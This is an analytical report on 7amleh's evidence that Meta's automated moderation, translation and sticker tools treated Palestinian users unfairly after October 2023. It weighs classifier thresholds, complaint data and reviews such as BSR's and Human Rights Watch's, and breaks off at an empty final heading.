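# 7amleh on automated moderation of Palestinian content after October 2023

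## What 7amleh does and how it gathers its evidence

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian organisation that campaigns for the rights of Palestinians online. Its name is the Arabic word for "campaign", spelt as in chat messages, with a 7 for a letter that the Latin alphabet lacks. It studies how social media companies treat Palestinian users and lobbies companies and governments to treat them better. 7amleh says its work in the first half of 2026 included briefings for members of the European Parliament and a tool that analyses online discussion in Arabic and Hebrew.

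Since the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, 7amleh has accused Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, of silencing Palestinians while leaving up hateful content directed at them. Software does much of the disputed moderation, and outsiders see only the results, such as missing posts, locked accounts and hidden comments. 7amleh's evidence therefore comes mostly from the people affected.

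7amleh gathers evidence through the Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations (7or), a website where users report removals, restrictions and hate speech. Users describe what happened and can attach a screenshot and say whether they are an activist, a journalist, a media outlet or something else. 7amleh uses the same records for research and advocacy (Cristiano, 2026, *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*).

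7amleh also takes cases directly to Meta as one of its Trusted Partners, outside organisations with a direct channel for flagging urgent cases and explaining local context. Between 2021 and 2025 it submitted 2,828 appeals, and Cristiano reports that Meta did not answer 1,355 of them, nearly half. In a December 2025 update, Meta (2025) wrote that it had reviewed the programme at the end of 2023, clarified its scope and given partners better tools, and that it was already responding faster. Both accounts can be true, since 7amleh's total includes the years before the changes.

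This double role lets 7amleh see Meta's replies, which most researchers never see. It also makes 7amleh a party to the dispute, and 7amleh decides what to count and how to label it.

### How automated moderation works

Facebook has too much content for people to read all of it, so Meta relies on classifiers, software that scores how likely a post or comment is to break a given rule. Engineers train each classifier on examples that human reviewers have already judged. Meta then sets a confidence threshold above which the software acts without human review. Items that score below it may stay up or go to a reviewer.

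Lowering the threshold hides more comments that break the rules, but also more that don't. Suppose a classifier's scores match the real odds, so that four in ten of the comments it scores at 40% break the rule. With the threshold at 90%, all of those comments stay visible, including the violations. With the threshold at 30%, Meta hides them all, including six permitted comments (false positives) for every four violations. A classifier that handles a dialect badly can do worse, because its scores no longer match the odds. One of 7amleh's main complaints about autumn 2023 is that Meta lowered the threshold for Palestinian content from 80% to 25%.

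When content is above the threshold, the software may hide a comment, remove a post, place it lower in people's feeds or keep it out of recommendations. A removal can also bring a strike against the account, and users with strikes can lose access to live video, advertising or, eventually, the account itself.

The dispute centres on Meta's Dangerous Organisations and Individuals (DOI) policy, which bars designated violent groups from the platforms and forbids other users to praise or support them. Meta's list of these groups, originally taken from US government lists, includes Hamas, which is an armed group and has also governed Gaza. The policy permits news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. But Meta removes posts when the user's intention is unclear, and it is hard for a classifier to distinguish a report about Hamas from praise for it.

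### The BSR review of May 2021

Users complained about this system before the war. In May 2021 the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, in East Jerusalem, set off protests, followed by rocket fire from Gaza and Israeli air strikes. Users said Meta was suppressing their posts about these events. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta had already begun planning a review, and it hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network, to carry it out. BSR (2022) published the results in September 2022.

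BSR's staff had interviewed Meta employees and outside groups, read individual cases and looked at internal data. They found that Meta both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew. Adjusting for the number of speakers, they found more over-enforcement in Arabic, meaning that Meta wrongly removed content or penalised accounts. They found more under-enforcement in Hebrew, meaning that content that broke the rules stayed up.

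This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software checked Arabic posts for violations but not Hebrew ones. The company had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because fewer people speak it and because the classifier was trained on the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand the content they were judging.

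Users collected strikes for posts that had broken no rule, and the strikes reduced their reach. Meta cleared these strikes only when users appealed and won. Some errors came from people rather than classifiers. An employee at one of Meta's contractors, working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a block list. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to one of the holiest mosques in Islam.

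BSR distinguished deliberate unequal treatment from policies that look neutral but affect some people more harshly. It found no evidence of deliberate bias, either in the company at large or among individual employees, but it did find several instances of unintentional bias. For example, Palestinians were more likely than others to violate the DOI policy because Hamas governed Gaza, and DOI penalties were especially steep. In a joint statement on the website of Human Rights Watch (2022), an international advocacy organisation, a coalition of rights groups welcomed the review but referred to Meta's "constant and deliberate actions to censor" Palestinians.

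BSR's comparison of Arabic and Hebrew is unusually strong evidence because BSR saw data that no campaigner has seen. But nobody had figures for how much rule-breaking content people in Israel or Palestine were posting, so BSR could not say how much Meta should have removed, or account for the possibility that one language had more violations than the other. BSR also stated that its findings were not an audit.

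By June 2025 Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, and had closed the other four without further action. According to a footnote, none of this means Meta accepts BSR's findings. Since November 2024 Meta has sent Arabic content to the moderators most likely to know the dialect. It set aside a proposal to give users a more exact reason for each strike, saying it already gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases.

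### What 7amleh's totals count

A few weeks into the war, 7amleh issued a briefing that listed 1,009 verified violations of Palestinian digital rights across all platforms since 7 October 2023. Of these, 411 were cases of censorship and 598 were hate speech, incitement or other harassment. Meta's platforms accounted for 627, of which 283 were censorship. The briefing separately reports the far larger count from the Violence Indicator, 7amleh's own language model for Hebrew posts. According to TRENDS MENA, a news site, 7amleh counted 4,400 violations in all of 2023, 69% of them after 7 October.

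A "violation" in these counts can be a complaint that a platform took down something a Palestinian posted or a complaint that it left up something hostile to Palestinians. The proportions vary widely. Censorship made up 41% of the cases in the autumn 2023 briefing, but only 23 of the 300 in 7amleh's *300 violations against Palestinian Digital Rights* (2025), which covers December 2025. For all of 2025, 7amleh's *Hashtag Palestine 2025* reports 3,452 violations and 538 censorship complaints. 7amleh's *Quarterly Report January – March 2026* counts 908 violations, of which removals and account restrictions made up less than 8%. X had the most cases that quarter, 261, all involving violent content that someone else had posted.

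The latest figure, in 7amleh's *July – September 2026 Quarterly Report*, is 308. The number of acts of censorship is probably several times smaller. The figure was 727 in the previous quarter and 808 in 7amleh's *Third Quarterly Report* (2024), but the drop does not show that censorship has collapsed. Hate speech may have fallen, or people may have sent in fewer reports. 7amleh's *Quarterly Report April – June 2026* gives a change in reporting as a possible cause of the fall in the monthly count from 307 to 114 in June 2026.

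Before that drop, the monthly totals were oddly steady: 300 in December, then 306, 302, 300, 306 and 307. 7amleh interpreted the steady totals in the first quarter as a sign that platforms were sticking to the same biased policies, but a monitoring team that could process only about 300 reports a month would produce similar totals. The platform breakdown for April to June 2026 also adds up to 812 rather than 727, and its numbers for Instagram, Facebook and TikTok are identical to those of the previous quarter, which looks like a copying error.

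Counts can differ widely between monitors. For April 2026, 7amleh counted 306 violations of all kinds, while Days of Palestine (2026) reported that the Palestinian group Sada Social recorded 682 cases of hate speech and verbal abuse alone.

### The 2026 study of 3,520 cases

The most thorough use of 7or's records so far is a study led by Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University and published by 7amleh in June 2026. It covers only moderation, so it avoids the problem of mixed totals. The researchers examined 3,520 cases that users had submitted between 1 January 2021 and 18 December 2025, split almost evenly between Facebook and Instagram. They coded each case for the rule Meta applied, the penalty and the company's response. 7amleh supplied the data and helped revise the draft, so the study is not an outside check on its work.

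Of the cases, 1,938 date from before 7 October 2023 and 1,582 from after. Because the first period is longer, the monthly averages are almost the same, about 58 before and 60 after. This is surprising, since 7amleh describes a sharp change. The May 2021 crisis probably raised the earlier figure, and people in Gaza without power or an internet connection could not fill in a form.

Most cases have no screenshot of what the user posted. Only 620, or 17.6%, came with an image of both the disputed content and Meta's action. Another 1,809 had a screenshot of the action alone. The remaining 1,091 had none, although for 464 the team could read correspondence between 7amleh and Meta. Whether Meta was wrong to act usually depends on the content, so for a large part of the dataset that judgement relies on the user's account of the post.

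The rule at issue is often just as hard to establish. The researchers could identify the rule in 1,144 cases, or 32.5%. Sometimes Meta had named it, but in many other cases they inferred it from the content. Cristiano treats the low figure as proof of Meta's lack of transparency. That may explain some of the missing rules, but others could be missing because users never passed on Meta's notice.

| Policy, where identifiable | Before 7 October 2023 | After |
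|---|---|---|
| DOI policy | 62.7% (439) | 48.4% (215) |
| Hateful Conduct | 9.4% (66) | 2.7% (12) |
| Violence and Incitement | 6.7% (47) | 4.7% (21) |
| Violent and Graphic Content | 3.4% (24) | 8.3% (37) |
| More than one policy | 8.4% (59) | 12.6% (56) |
| Other | 9.3% (65) | 23.2% (103) |
| Total | 700 | 444 |

Over the five years, the DOI policy accounts for 654 cases, which is 57.2% of those with an identifiable rule but under a fifth of all 3,520 cases. Nobody knows how the 2,376 cases without an identifiable rule would divide among the policies. If Meta names the DOI policy more readily than others, or if researchers find it easier to infer, 57.2% is too high an estimate of its share of all cases.

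The DOI share fell after October 2023, which counts against Cristiano's argument that Meta widened the policy that December but does not refute it. A wider rule can catch more posts and still account for a smaller share if Meta also applies its other rules more often. The figures also come from complaints, not a record of everything Meta removed.

Meta's reversals are firmer evidence. It restored content or accounts in 102 of the DOI cases, and reversed its decision in 926 cases overall after 7amleh took them up. It acknowledged 14 mistaken removals before 7 October 2023 and 248 after. Cristiano takes the increase to mean that moderation became less accurate, though Meta may simply have become more willing to admit mistakes. The study's before-and-after comparison counts 17 restorations before that date and 330 after. Together these fall well short of 926, which suggests that the comparison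 covers only a subset of the cases.

From this evidence Cristiano concludes that Meta is committing "platformicide", the structural and intentional erasure of Palestinians from its platforms. The word is modelled on "spacio-cide", the sociologist Sari Hanafi's term for Israel's treatment of Palestinian land. The evidence cannot establish intent. Case files record only what happened to accounts, and BSR, which did interview Meta's staff, found no intentional bias. A better argument would be that Meta has known about these faults since at least 2022 and that many of them persist, which would support a serious charge of neglect but would not show that Meta intended them.

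### Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases

Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) uses a separate set of reports. In October 2023 the organisation posted a call in English, Arabic and Hebrew for evidence of online censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine, asking for screenshots, Meta's notices and details of any appeal. By 28 November it had 1,285 reports. Its researchers discarded those with too little proof, screened the rest for incitement and kept 1,050. Of these, 1,049 concerned peaceful support for Palestine and one support for Israel.

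That ratio may not reflect censorship overall, as Human Rights Watch itself warns. The Hebrew version of the call went out only on X, and people who follow a human rights organisation are not a representative sample of users. The researchers also excluded cases if they could not confirm that the post was peaceful support for Palestine or Palestinians, which made a balanced result less likely.

Six kinds of restriction each appeared at least 100 times in the cases, including removed posts, suspended accounts, blocked commenting and shadowbanning (an unannounced reduction of an account's reach). In more than 300 cases, users showed that they could not appeal, often because the button did not work. Instagram and Facebook repeatedly removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam. Human Rights Watch judged the censorship "systemic and global" and attributed it to the DOI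 policy, erratic use of the exception for newsworthy posts, apparent deference to government requests and heavy reliance on automation.

Meta cited its spam rule most often in Human Rights Watch's cases, whereas in the 7or data the DOI policy dominates and spam does not appear by name. Language may explain some of the difference. Almost all of Human Rights Watch's cases were in English, and only 27 were in Arabic or one of five European languages. They therefore provide little evidence about the Arabic classifiers that worried BSR, but they suggest that the problem also affects content in other languages.

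Meta conceded to Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures in a conflict could end up limiting "harmless or even helpful content", and that it might not manage to review everything in busy periods. But in a statement to the Guardian, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors pro-Palestine voices on a global scale*, the company said the claim that it deliberately and systemically suppresses any voice was false. It also said it was misleading to offer 1,000 examples, out of an enormous volume of posts, as proof.

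Meta is right that a collection of complaints cannot show how common the errors are. A thousand errors could be a tiny fraction of what people posted about the war, or a small part of a much larger number of errors. Meta could work this out, but as Human Rights Watch points out, it does not publish error rates for its automated tools.

### What complaints can prove

Cases that people choose to send in are good evidence of which kinds of moderation errors occur. A single well-documented wrongful removal shows that such removals happen. If a hundred share a feature, such as a neutral mention of Hamas in a news item, that suggests a fault in the system rather than one reviewer's mistake.

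The reports 7or collects cannot show what share of permitted Palestinian posts Meta acts on. To show that Meta treats Palestinians more harshly than other users, a researcher would need to know how many permitted posts Palestinians made and how many of those Meta acted on, along with the same two numbers for a comparable group. 7or records only the second of these four numbers, and an unknown part of it.

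Proportions within the complaints are unreliable for the same reason. Suspensions are the largest category in the 2026 study, at 33.7% of cases, ahead of restrictions at 29.5% and content removals at 25%. Cristiano infers from this that Meta mainly punishes accounts, not individual posts. But someone locked out of an account has a strong reason to file a report, while someone whose comment Meta has hidden may never find out. Suspensions could therefore be the largest category of complaints even if Meta hides far more comments than it suspends accounts.

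Cristiano concedes that the sample is neither neutral nor random, and that the study measures wrongful moderation as users report it, not how likely Palestinian content is to be wrongly moderated "relative to other content". Cristiano writes that this comparison is impossible while Meta keeps its data closed. The closest anyone has come is BSR's finding on Arabic and Hebrew, which used Meta's internal data and covers a single month in 2021.

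## How Meta lowered the score needed to hide comments

In October 2023 Meta began hiding Instagram comments at scores well below its usual threshold, and it set the lowest threshold for the Palestinian territories. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) first reported this in the Wall Street Journal on 21 October, using internal Meta documents. Their article was titled *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories*.

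### From 80% to 25%

Instagram normally hides a comment when a classifier calculates at least an 80% chance that it is hostile speech, which includes harassment and incitement to violence. After the 7 October attack, hateful comments from the region surged. Ynetnews, summarizing the Journal's story in *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, put the overall increase in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories at five- to tenfold.

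Meta first lowered the threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, according to the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington. Meta was satisfied with the results in the four countries, but hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. Meta then lowered the threshold to 25% for the Palestinian territories only.

In the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published in December 2024, a person who leaked Instagram documents said Meta began treating Palestinian comments more harshly within a week of the attack. The BBC gave no percentages, but the date and the target match the cut to 25%, and Meta confirmed that it had taken the measure.

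Some Meta staff objected to the change. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, and one employee wrote in an internal forum for Muslim staff that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment". An engineer warned colleagues that the change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

### Whose comments Meta hid

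Later accounts differ on whether Meta removed the comments or hid them. The Middle East Institute writes that Meta removed them, while *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), an investigation of Instagram by the technology news site The Markup, describes a threshold for hiding them. Hiding is better supported. Users told 7amleh that Instagram had moved their comments to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them, and 7amleh described comments with Palestinian flags as hidden rather than deleted.

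Many people whose comments were hidden probably never knew. In early 2024, The Markup's reporters deliberately broke Instagram's rules on spam and bullying in comments on their own test accounts. Instagram moved most of the comments to a "View hidden comments" section or made them invisible to everyone except the commenter. It didn't notify the commenters or let them appeal.

The 25% threshold seems to have depended on the commenter's location rather than the comment's subject. The Journal's reporters referred to comments "from the Palestinian territories", and Meta told the BBC that it was responding to hateful content coming from there. If so, a comment about Gaza written in London still came under the 80% threshold, one by a Palestinian citizen of Israel came under the 40% threshold, and one about football from Ramallah came under the 25% threshold. Calling this a 25% threshold for Palestinian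 content, as people often do, is therefore too broad.

A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. By that standard, moderation is fair when people see about as much hostility from one place as from another. The employees who objected wanted Meta to apply the same threshold to every commenter, but Meta could not do that and also equalize the hostility people saw. Meta hid a comment that scored 30% if its author was in Ramallah, but left it visible if the author was in Tel Aviv or Beirut.

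Hostile comments would also have kept appearing if the classifier was bad at Palestinian Arabic and gave many of them low scores. BSR had suspected this weakness in 2022, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools still performed poorly on the dialect. If the classifier was at fault, Meta was making up for its errors by lowering the score needed to hide a comment, which also hid more harmless comments. Meta has not published the counts needed to tell how much of the problem came from the commenters and how much from the classifier.

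### What the cut does to harmless comments

An invented example shows how lowering the threshold hides more harmless comments. Suppose the classifier scores 50 comments above 80%, of which 45 are hostile, and another 150 between 25% and 80%, of which 60 are hostile. With the threshold at 80%, Meta hides 45 hostile comments and 5 harmless ones. With the threshold at 25%, it hides 105 hostile comments and 95 harmless ones. The lower threshold hides more than twice as many hostile comments, but 19 times as many harmless ones.

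These numbers hold only if the scores match the real odds that a comment is hostile, and a weak language model's scores may not. If the classifier scores harmless remarks in Palestinian Arabic too high, only 30 of the 150 comments in the middle range might be hostile. Meta would then hide 75 hostile comments and 125 harmless ones.

BSR had asked Meta to assess whether it should build a classifier for particular Arabic dialects. In its September 2023 update, Meta (2023) marked the assessment complete and said it would add software to recognise which dialect a post was in, but it did not announce a classifier for any particular dialect. Meta also wrote that it may set up an operations centre during a crisis to watch for over- and under-enforcement, and it set up a special operations centre that October. It may therefore know roughly how many harmless comments it hid.

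### Two other thresholds

Accounts of this period often merge the comment threshold with two other changes. In one, announced on 13 October 2023, Meta said it would stop recommending Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts at a lower score than before if they might break its rules or came close to doing so. BNN Bloomberg covered the change at the time in *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content*. These posts stay up and followers can still see them, but Meta doesn't suggest them to anyone else. Cristiano's overview of Meta's policy changes lists the announcement as a lower threshold for "moderation" with more takedowns of Palestinian content, but the announcement's passage about thresholds concerns only recommendations.

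The other change affected removals. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023, Meta told the Board that it had lowered the score at which its classifier for violent and graphic content removes a post. The change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages, so it did not single out Palestinians as the 25% comment threshold did.

To keep people from losing their accounts through its mistakes, Meta also withheld strikes when software removed a copy of a video that its staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board mentions no such protection for people when a classifier removed their posts because of the score it gave them.

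The video in the case appeared on Instagram in the second week of November 2023. It showed dead or injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed it as graphic content and then rejected the user's appeal. No person looked at the video at either stage.

After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. Meta could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibit, but conceded that the post should have stayed up even if organs were visible, because the user was raising awareness. The Board overturned the original removal and accepted the warning screen, but objected to Meta excluding the video from recommendations to adults. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech, but did not think safety justified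 erring on the side of removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes.

The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. This is uncertain, because the software rejected the appeal with "a high confidence level", and a high score might have led to removal under the old threshold too. The larger problem, which raising the threshold again would not have fixed, was that Meta's software did not account for why the user had posted the video.

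### When the changes ended

Meta called the changes temporary but set no public end date. The lower removal thresholds were still in force on 11 December 2023, according to the Board. In its September 2024 update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2024) described its work on Arabic and Hebrew moderation up to the end of June 2024 but did not mention the thresholds.

In December 2024 Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war. It did not say when it reversed the changes for comments, recommendations or removals. The 25% threshold could have lasted from a few weeks to about 14 months.

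### Comments with Palestinian flags

In the same weeks, users noticed that Instagram was hiding comments with a Palestinian flag emoji and labelling them "potentially offensive". In *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis*, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed to The Intercept that the company hid such comments in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. He cited the DOI policy and a ban on celebrating or mocking anyone's death, and said Meta had no special rule for the flag.

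That explanation makes sense for a row of flags under a post about murdered Israelis. It seems not to explain why Meta hid another comment that The Intercept reviewed, made up of coloured hearts and the Moroccan and Palestinian flags, under a video of a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Jordan. Two other hidden comments contained only hashtags, such as #Gaza and #ceasefirenow. The article does not describe the post that received the three-flag comment in its headline, so that comment could have been a celebration or a harmless show of support.

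It is also unclear whether the lower comment thresholds were responsible, because nobody has published these comments' scores or their writers' locations. But three emojis give a classifier very little information, and a lower threshold most affects comments with uncertain scores.

Cristiano describes similar cases outside the comments. Instagram restricted two accounts because of a Palestinian flag in the profile picture or bio, and removed a photograph of graduates holding one. Another user received a warning and a restriction after a post that contained only the flag emoji. These four examples are too few to support Cristiano's conclusion that the flag by itself triggers moderation. A great many people display the flag online, and if that were enough to trigger moderation, 7amleh would probably have received far more complaints about it.

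### The Hebrew classifier

While Meta was hiding more comments from Palestinians, it was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments. Meta had built the classifier for hostile speech by September 2022, in response to the gap that BSR described. In September 2023 it marked BSR's recommendation on Hebrew classifiers as complete, meaning it would publish no further updates. The next month, according to the Journal, Meta acknowledged internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the software to work properly.

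This weakens Meta's argument that it was aiming for equal results. Lowering the threshold to 40% in Israel would not have affected Hebrew comments that no classifier had scored, but it could have affected Arabic comments, many of them by Palestinian citizens of Israel. Meta may have relied on human reviewers for Hebrew instead, and it said in its September 2024 update that it had increased its Hebrew moderation resources. The update gave no figures for the classifier's accuracy.

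Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director and co-founder, told The Intercept that the classifier seemed "very ineffective". He said that since the start of the war, 7amleh had received hundreds of reports of Hebrew incitement that was still online. The Intercept searched for a Hebrew hashtag that roughly means "erase Gaza" and found dozens of posts. These examples show that Meta missed a good deal of hostile Hebrew content, but not what proportion.

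Meta may not have known the proportion either. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reported that documents from a former employee indicated Meta had a system for checking how well it moderated Arabic but none for Hebrew. That October, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and 11 other groups wrote to Meta about its weak moderation of Hebrew (*Israel and Palestine*, 2024). 7amleh was still making the same complaint in *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content Against Palestinians During Genocide in Gaza* (2025).

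### Did lower thresholds cause more errors?

Cristiano argues that the lower threshold of 13 October led Meta to make more mistakes about Palestinian users. The evidence is that Meta reversed more of its decisions afterwards, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which cases one counts.

| Outcome | Before 7 October 2023 | After | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta restored content or an account | 24% | 30% | All cases |
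| Meta called a removal incorrect | 0.8% (14) | 23.0% (248) | Appeals by 7amleh |
| Meta did not reply | 58.8% (1,013) | 31.8% (342) | Appeals by 7amleh |
| Meta restored content or an account, with a clear reply | 2.2% (17) | 44.2% (330) | Appeals with a clear reply |

Cristiano describes the rise from 24% to 30% as a change in the success rate of appeals, but the totals add up only if these are percentages of all cases. As a percentage of appeals, restorations rose from about 27% to 44%. 7amleh had also become more selective, appealing roughly 68% of its cases after October 2023, compared with 89% before. If it dropped the weaker cases, a larger share of its appeals would have succeeded even if Meta was no less accurate than before.

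The much-quoted rise from 2.2% to 44.2% is mostly a change in how Meta communicated. Before October 2023, Meta restored content or accounts in about 465 cases but gave a clear reply in only 17, probably the 14 removals and three restrictions that it admitted were incorrect. Afterwards, it restored content or accounts in about 475 cases and gave a clear reply in 330. Because the later period is shorter, restorations rose from about 14 a month to 18, far less than the twentyfold rise in the percentage. Meta also began answering more appeals, perhaps partly because of the changes it made to the Trusted Partner programme after its review at the end of 2023.

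The researchers' own judgements changed in a similar way. Among appeals with a clear reply, they rated 20.6% of Meta's decisions as unfair before October 2023 and 51.5% after. The share they could not judge fell from 73.6% to 42.7%. Among the decisions they could judge, the unfair share rose from 78% to 90%.

So errors may well have increased, but it is hard to attribute them to the recommendation threshold. Most of the cases are suspensions, restrictions and takedowns, whereas withholding a post from recommendations does not delete it or lock anyone out of an account. The effect of the 25% comment threshold is also hard to test because the data has no category for hidden comments. The lower removal thresholds are a more likely cause. Cases under the graphic content rule became more common after October 2023, even though the researchers could match fewer cases overall to a rule. But the war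 also produced far more graphic footage, which would have increased these cases under any threshold.

There is no comparison group of users unaffected by the changes, and the number of cases 7or received each month barely rose. 7amleh's records could support a better test because they run to December 2025, a year after Meta said it had reversed the changes, but Cristiano treats everything after 7 October 2023 as a single period. Meta loosened several other rules in January 2025, so comparing the periods before and after the reversal would not isolate the effect of the thresholds. Even so, if the lower thresholds caused many of the errors, Meta should have had fewer decisions to reverse in 2025 than in the first months of the war.

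## Errors in translation, generated stickers and the reading of words and images

In the weeks when Meta was hiding more Palestinian comments, two of its other tools misrepresented Palestinians. Instagram's translation feature added the word "terrorists" to a bio containing the word "Palestinian", and WhatsApp's sticker generator drew armed children when people typed "Palestine". Critics of Meta treat both errors as part of the same bias as the hidden comments, although neither error was censorship.

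### "Palestinian terrorists"

In October 2023 a TikTok user called ytkingkhan posted a video of his Instagram profile bio, which contained the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic for "praise be to God". When he pressed "See translation", Instagram displayed "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." He isn't Palestinian, but he wanted to check a fault that a friend had noticed. He then tried the Arabic phrase alone, and Instagram correctly translated it as "Thank God". 404 Media, a technology news site, first reported the error on 19 October.

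The test rules out the Arabic phrase as the sole cause. But he had removed the English word and the flag together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered, and 404 Media describes no test with "Syrian" or "Israeli" in place of "Palestinian". After he posted about the fault, the translation of his bio read "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah", without the invented clause about freedom.

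Meta apologised as soon as 404 Media sent it the evidence. It apologised again in Gizmodo's *Instagram Apologizes for Putting 'Terrorist' In Palestinian Users' Bios*, saying it had fixed a brief fault that had produced the "inappropriate Arabic translations". Meta did not publish the cause of the fault or say how many profiles it affected.

The internal documents behind the Wall Street Journal's story of 21 October, as reported in The Verge's *Meta's moderators can't agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023), partly explain the error. Meta had declared a "site event", its term for a problem that staff must fix at once, because its systems were mistranslating several harmless Arabic references to Palestinians. Its investigators blamed "hallucinations" by a machine learning system. In translation, a hallucination is fluent output that the original doesn't support. This doesn't explain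 why the system added "terrorists" in particular.

Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, offered an explanation in 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Modern translation models process a stretch of text together rather than word by word, and produce the most likely English based on patterns in enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the internet. If "Palestinian" often appears near "terrorists" in that writing, the model can add "terrorists" when translating "Palestinian". Nicholas said the association must have come from somewhere in the model's training data. The bio's unusual mix of two languages and an emoji probably also left more room for error.

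Bhatia also pointed to the shortage of training data in Arabic dialects. That seems a weaker explanation, because "praise be to God" is among the most common phrases in Arabic and Instagram translated it correctly when it appeared alone. Both researchers said they could not be certain. Meta would not tell 404 Media how the error happened, and it was unclear whether Instagram was using SeamlessM4T, the translation model Meta had released that August.

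The person whose profile is mistranslated may never find out, since people have little reason to translate their own bios. Readers who need the translation can't check it against the original. Al Sharou (2025) argues in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation* that such errors can spread false information for that reason.

### WhatsApp's armed children

Two weeks later the Guardian tested a WhatsApp feature, not yet open to all users, that generates stickers from a typed prompt. The results below come from two summaries of its story, Arab News' *WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'* (2023) and NDTV's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books*.

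| Prompt | Stickers |
|---|---|
| "Muslim boy Palestine" | Four children, one with an AK-47-style rifle |
| "Palestine" | A hand holding a gun; in another test, a man with a rifle |
| "Israeli boy" | Children playing football and reading |
| "Israel army" | Soldiers smiling and praying |
| "Israel" | A man with an Israeli flag; a dancer |

The prompt "Palestinian" also produced armed figures. Accounts differ on how consistent the results were. NDTV reports that several users got the same result, while Mezha.Media's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023) reports that results differed between users but that all three Palestinian prompts produced weapons in some form. Both may be right if the drawings varied but kept including guns.

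Meta employees had already reported the problem internally. Kevin McAlister, a Meta spokesperson, said the company was working on it and that, "as with all generative AI systems", the models could return inaccurate or inappropriate results. Senator Mehreen Faruqi called on Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety commissioner, to investigate. "How many more racist 'bugs' need to be exposed before serious action is taken?" she asked in the Australian Greens' *Meta's racist depictions of gun-wielding Palestinian children needs urgent investigation* (2023).

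An image generator learns from a huge number of captioned pictures. The prompt "Palestine" doesn't specify a person, an age or an activity, so the model fills in whatever tended to accompany the word in its training pictures. Many news photographs with "Palestine" in the caption show fighting. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, calls this "stereotyping bias": the model links a group to a role, trait or visual cue that nobody asked for. Researchers had described the problem well before WhatsApp's feature appeared. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that stereotypes persisted even when the prompt explicitly tried to counter them.

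Training pictures don't explain the unarmed Israeli soldiers as easily, since photographs of soldiers often show rifles. Meta may have had a filter that kept weapons out of some stickers and missed others, or the Guardian may have happened to get an unusual batch of stickers.

So few images give only a rough estimate of how often the model adds guns. If one of four images shows an armed child, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 80%. Four images of unarmed Israeli boys would be compatible with a true rate of armed images as high as 60%. The fault was real, because guns appeared for three separate prompts and none had asked for a weapon. Measuring how often it happened would require running each prompt hundreds of times. Adding "Ukrainian boy" and "Jordanian boy" would help to show whether the model associated guns with Palestinians specifically or with any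 place at war.

No published study seems to have repeated the Guardian's test on WhatsApp. Studies of other image generators find related stereotypes, but they mostly prompt for violence or terrorism and check which groups appear, whereas the Guardian prompted for Palestinians and checked for guns. *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-image Models at Scale* (2023) found that prompts about violence often produced images of certain groups, including Muslims. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, drew Middle Eastern people for more than 90% of prompts related to terrorists. A model could draw nearly every terrorist as Middle Eastern and still put a gun in very few pictures of Palestinians.

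*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) gives an idea of the work needed to measure bias properly. Its researchers generated about 2,400 images with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, and four of the researchers labelled the results by hand. Comics and storyboards showed more bias than photographs, and Korean prompts produced more bias than English ones. Bias rates for photographs generated from English prompts may therefore be a poor guide to cartoon stickers or to Arabic prompts.

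### Hospital pictures removed as nudity

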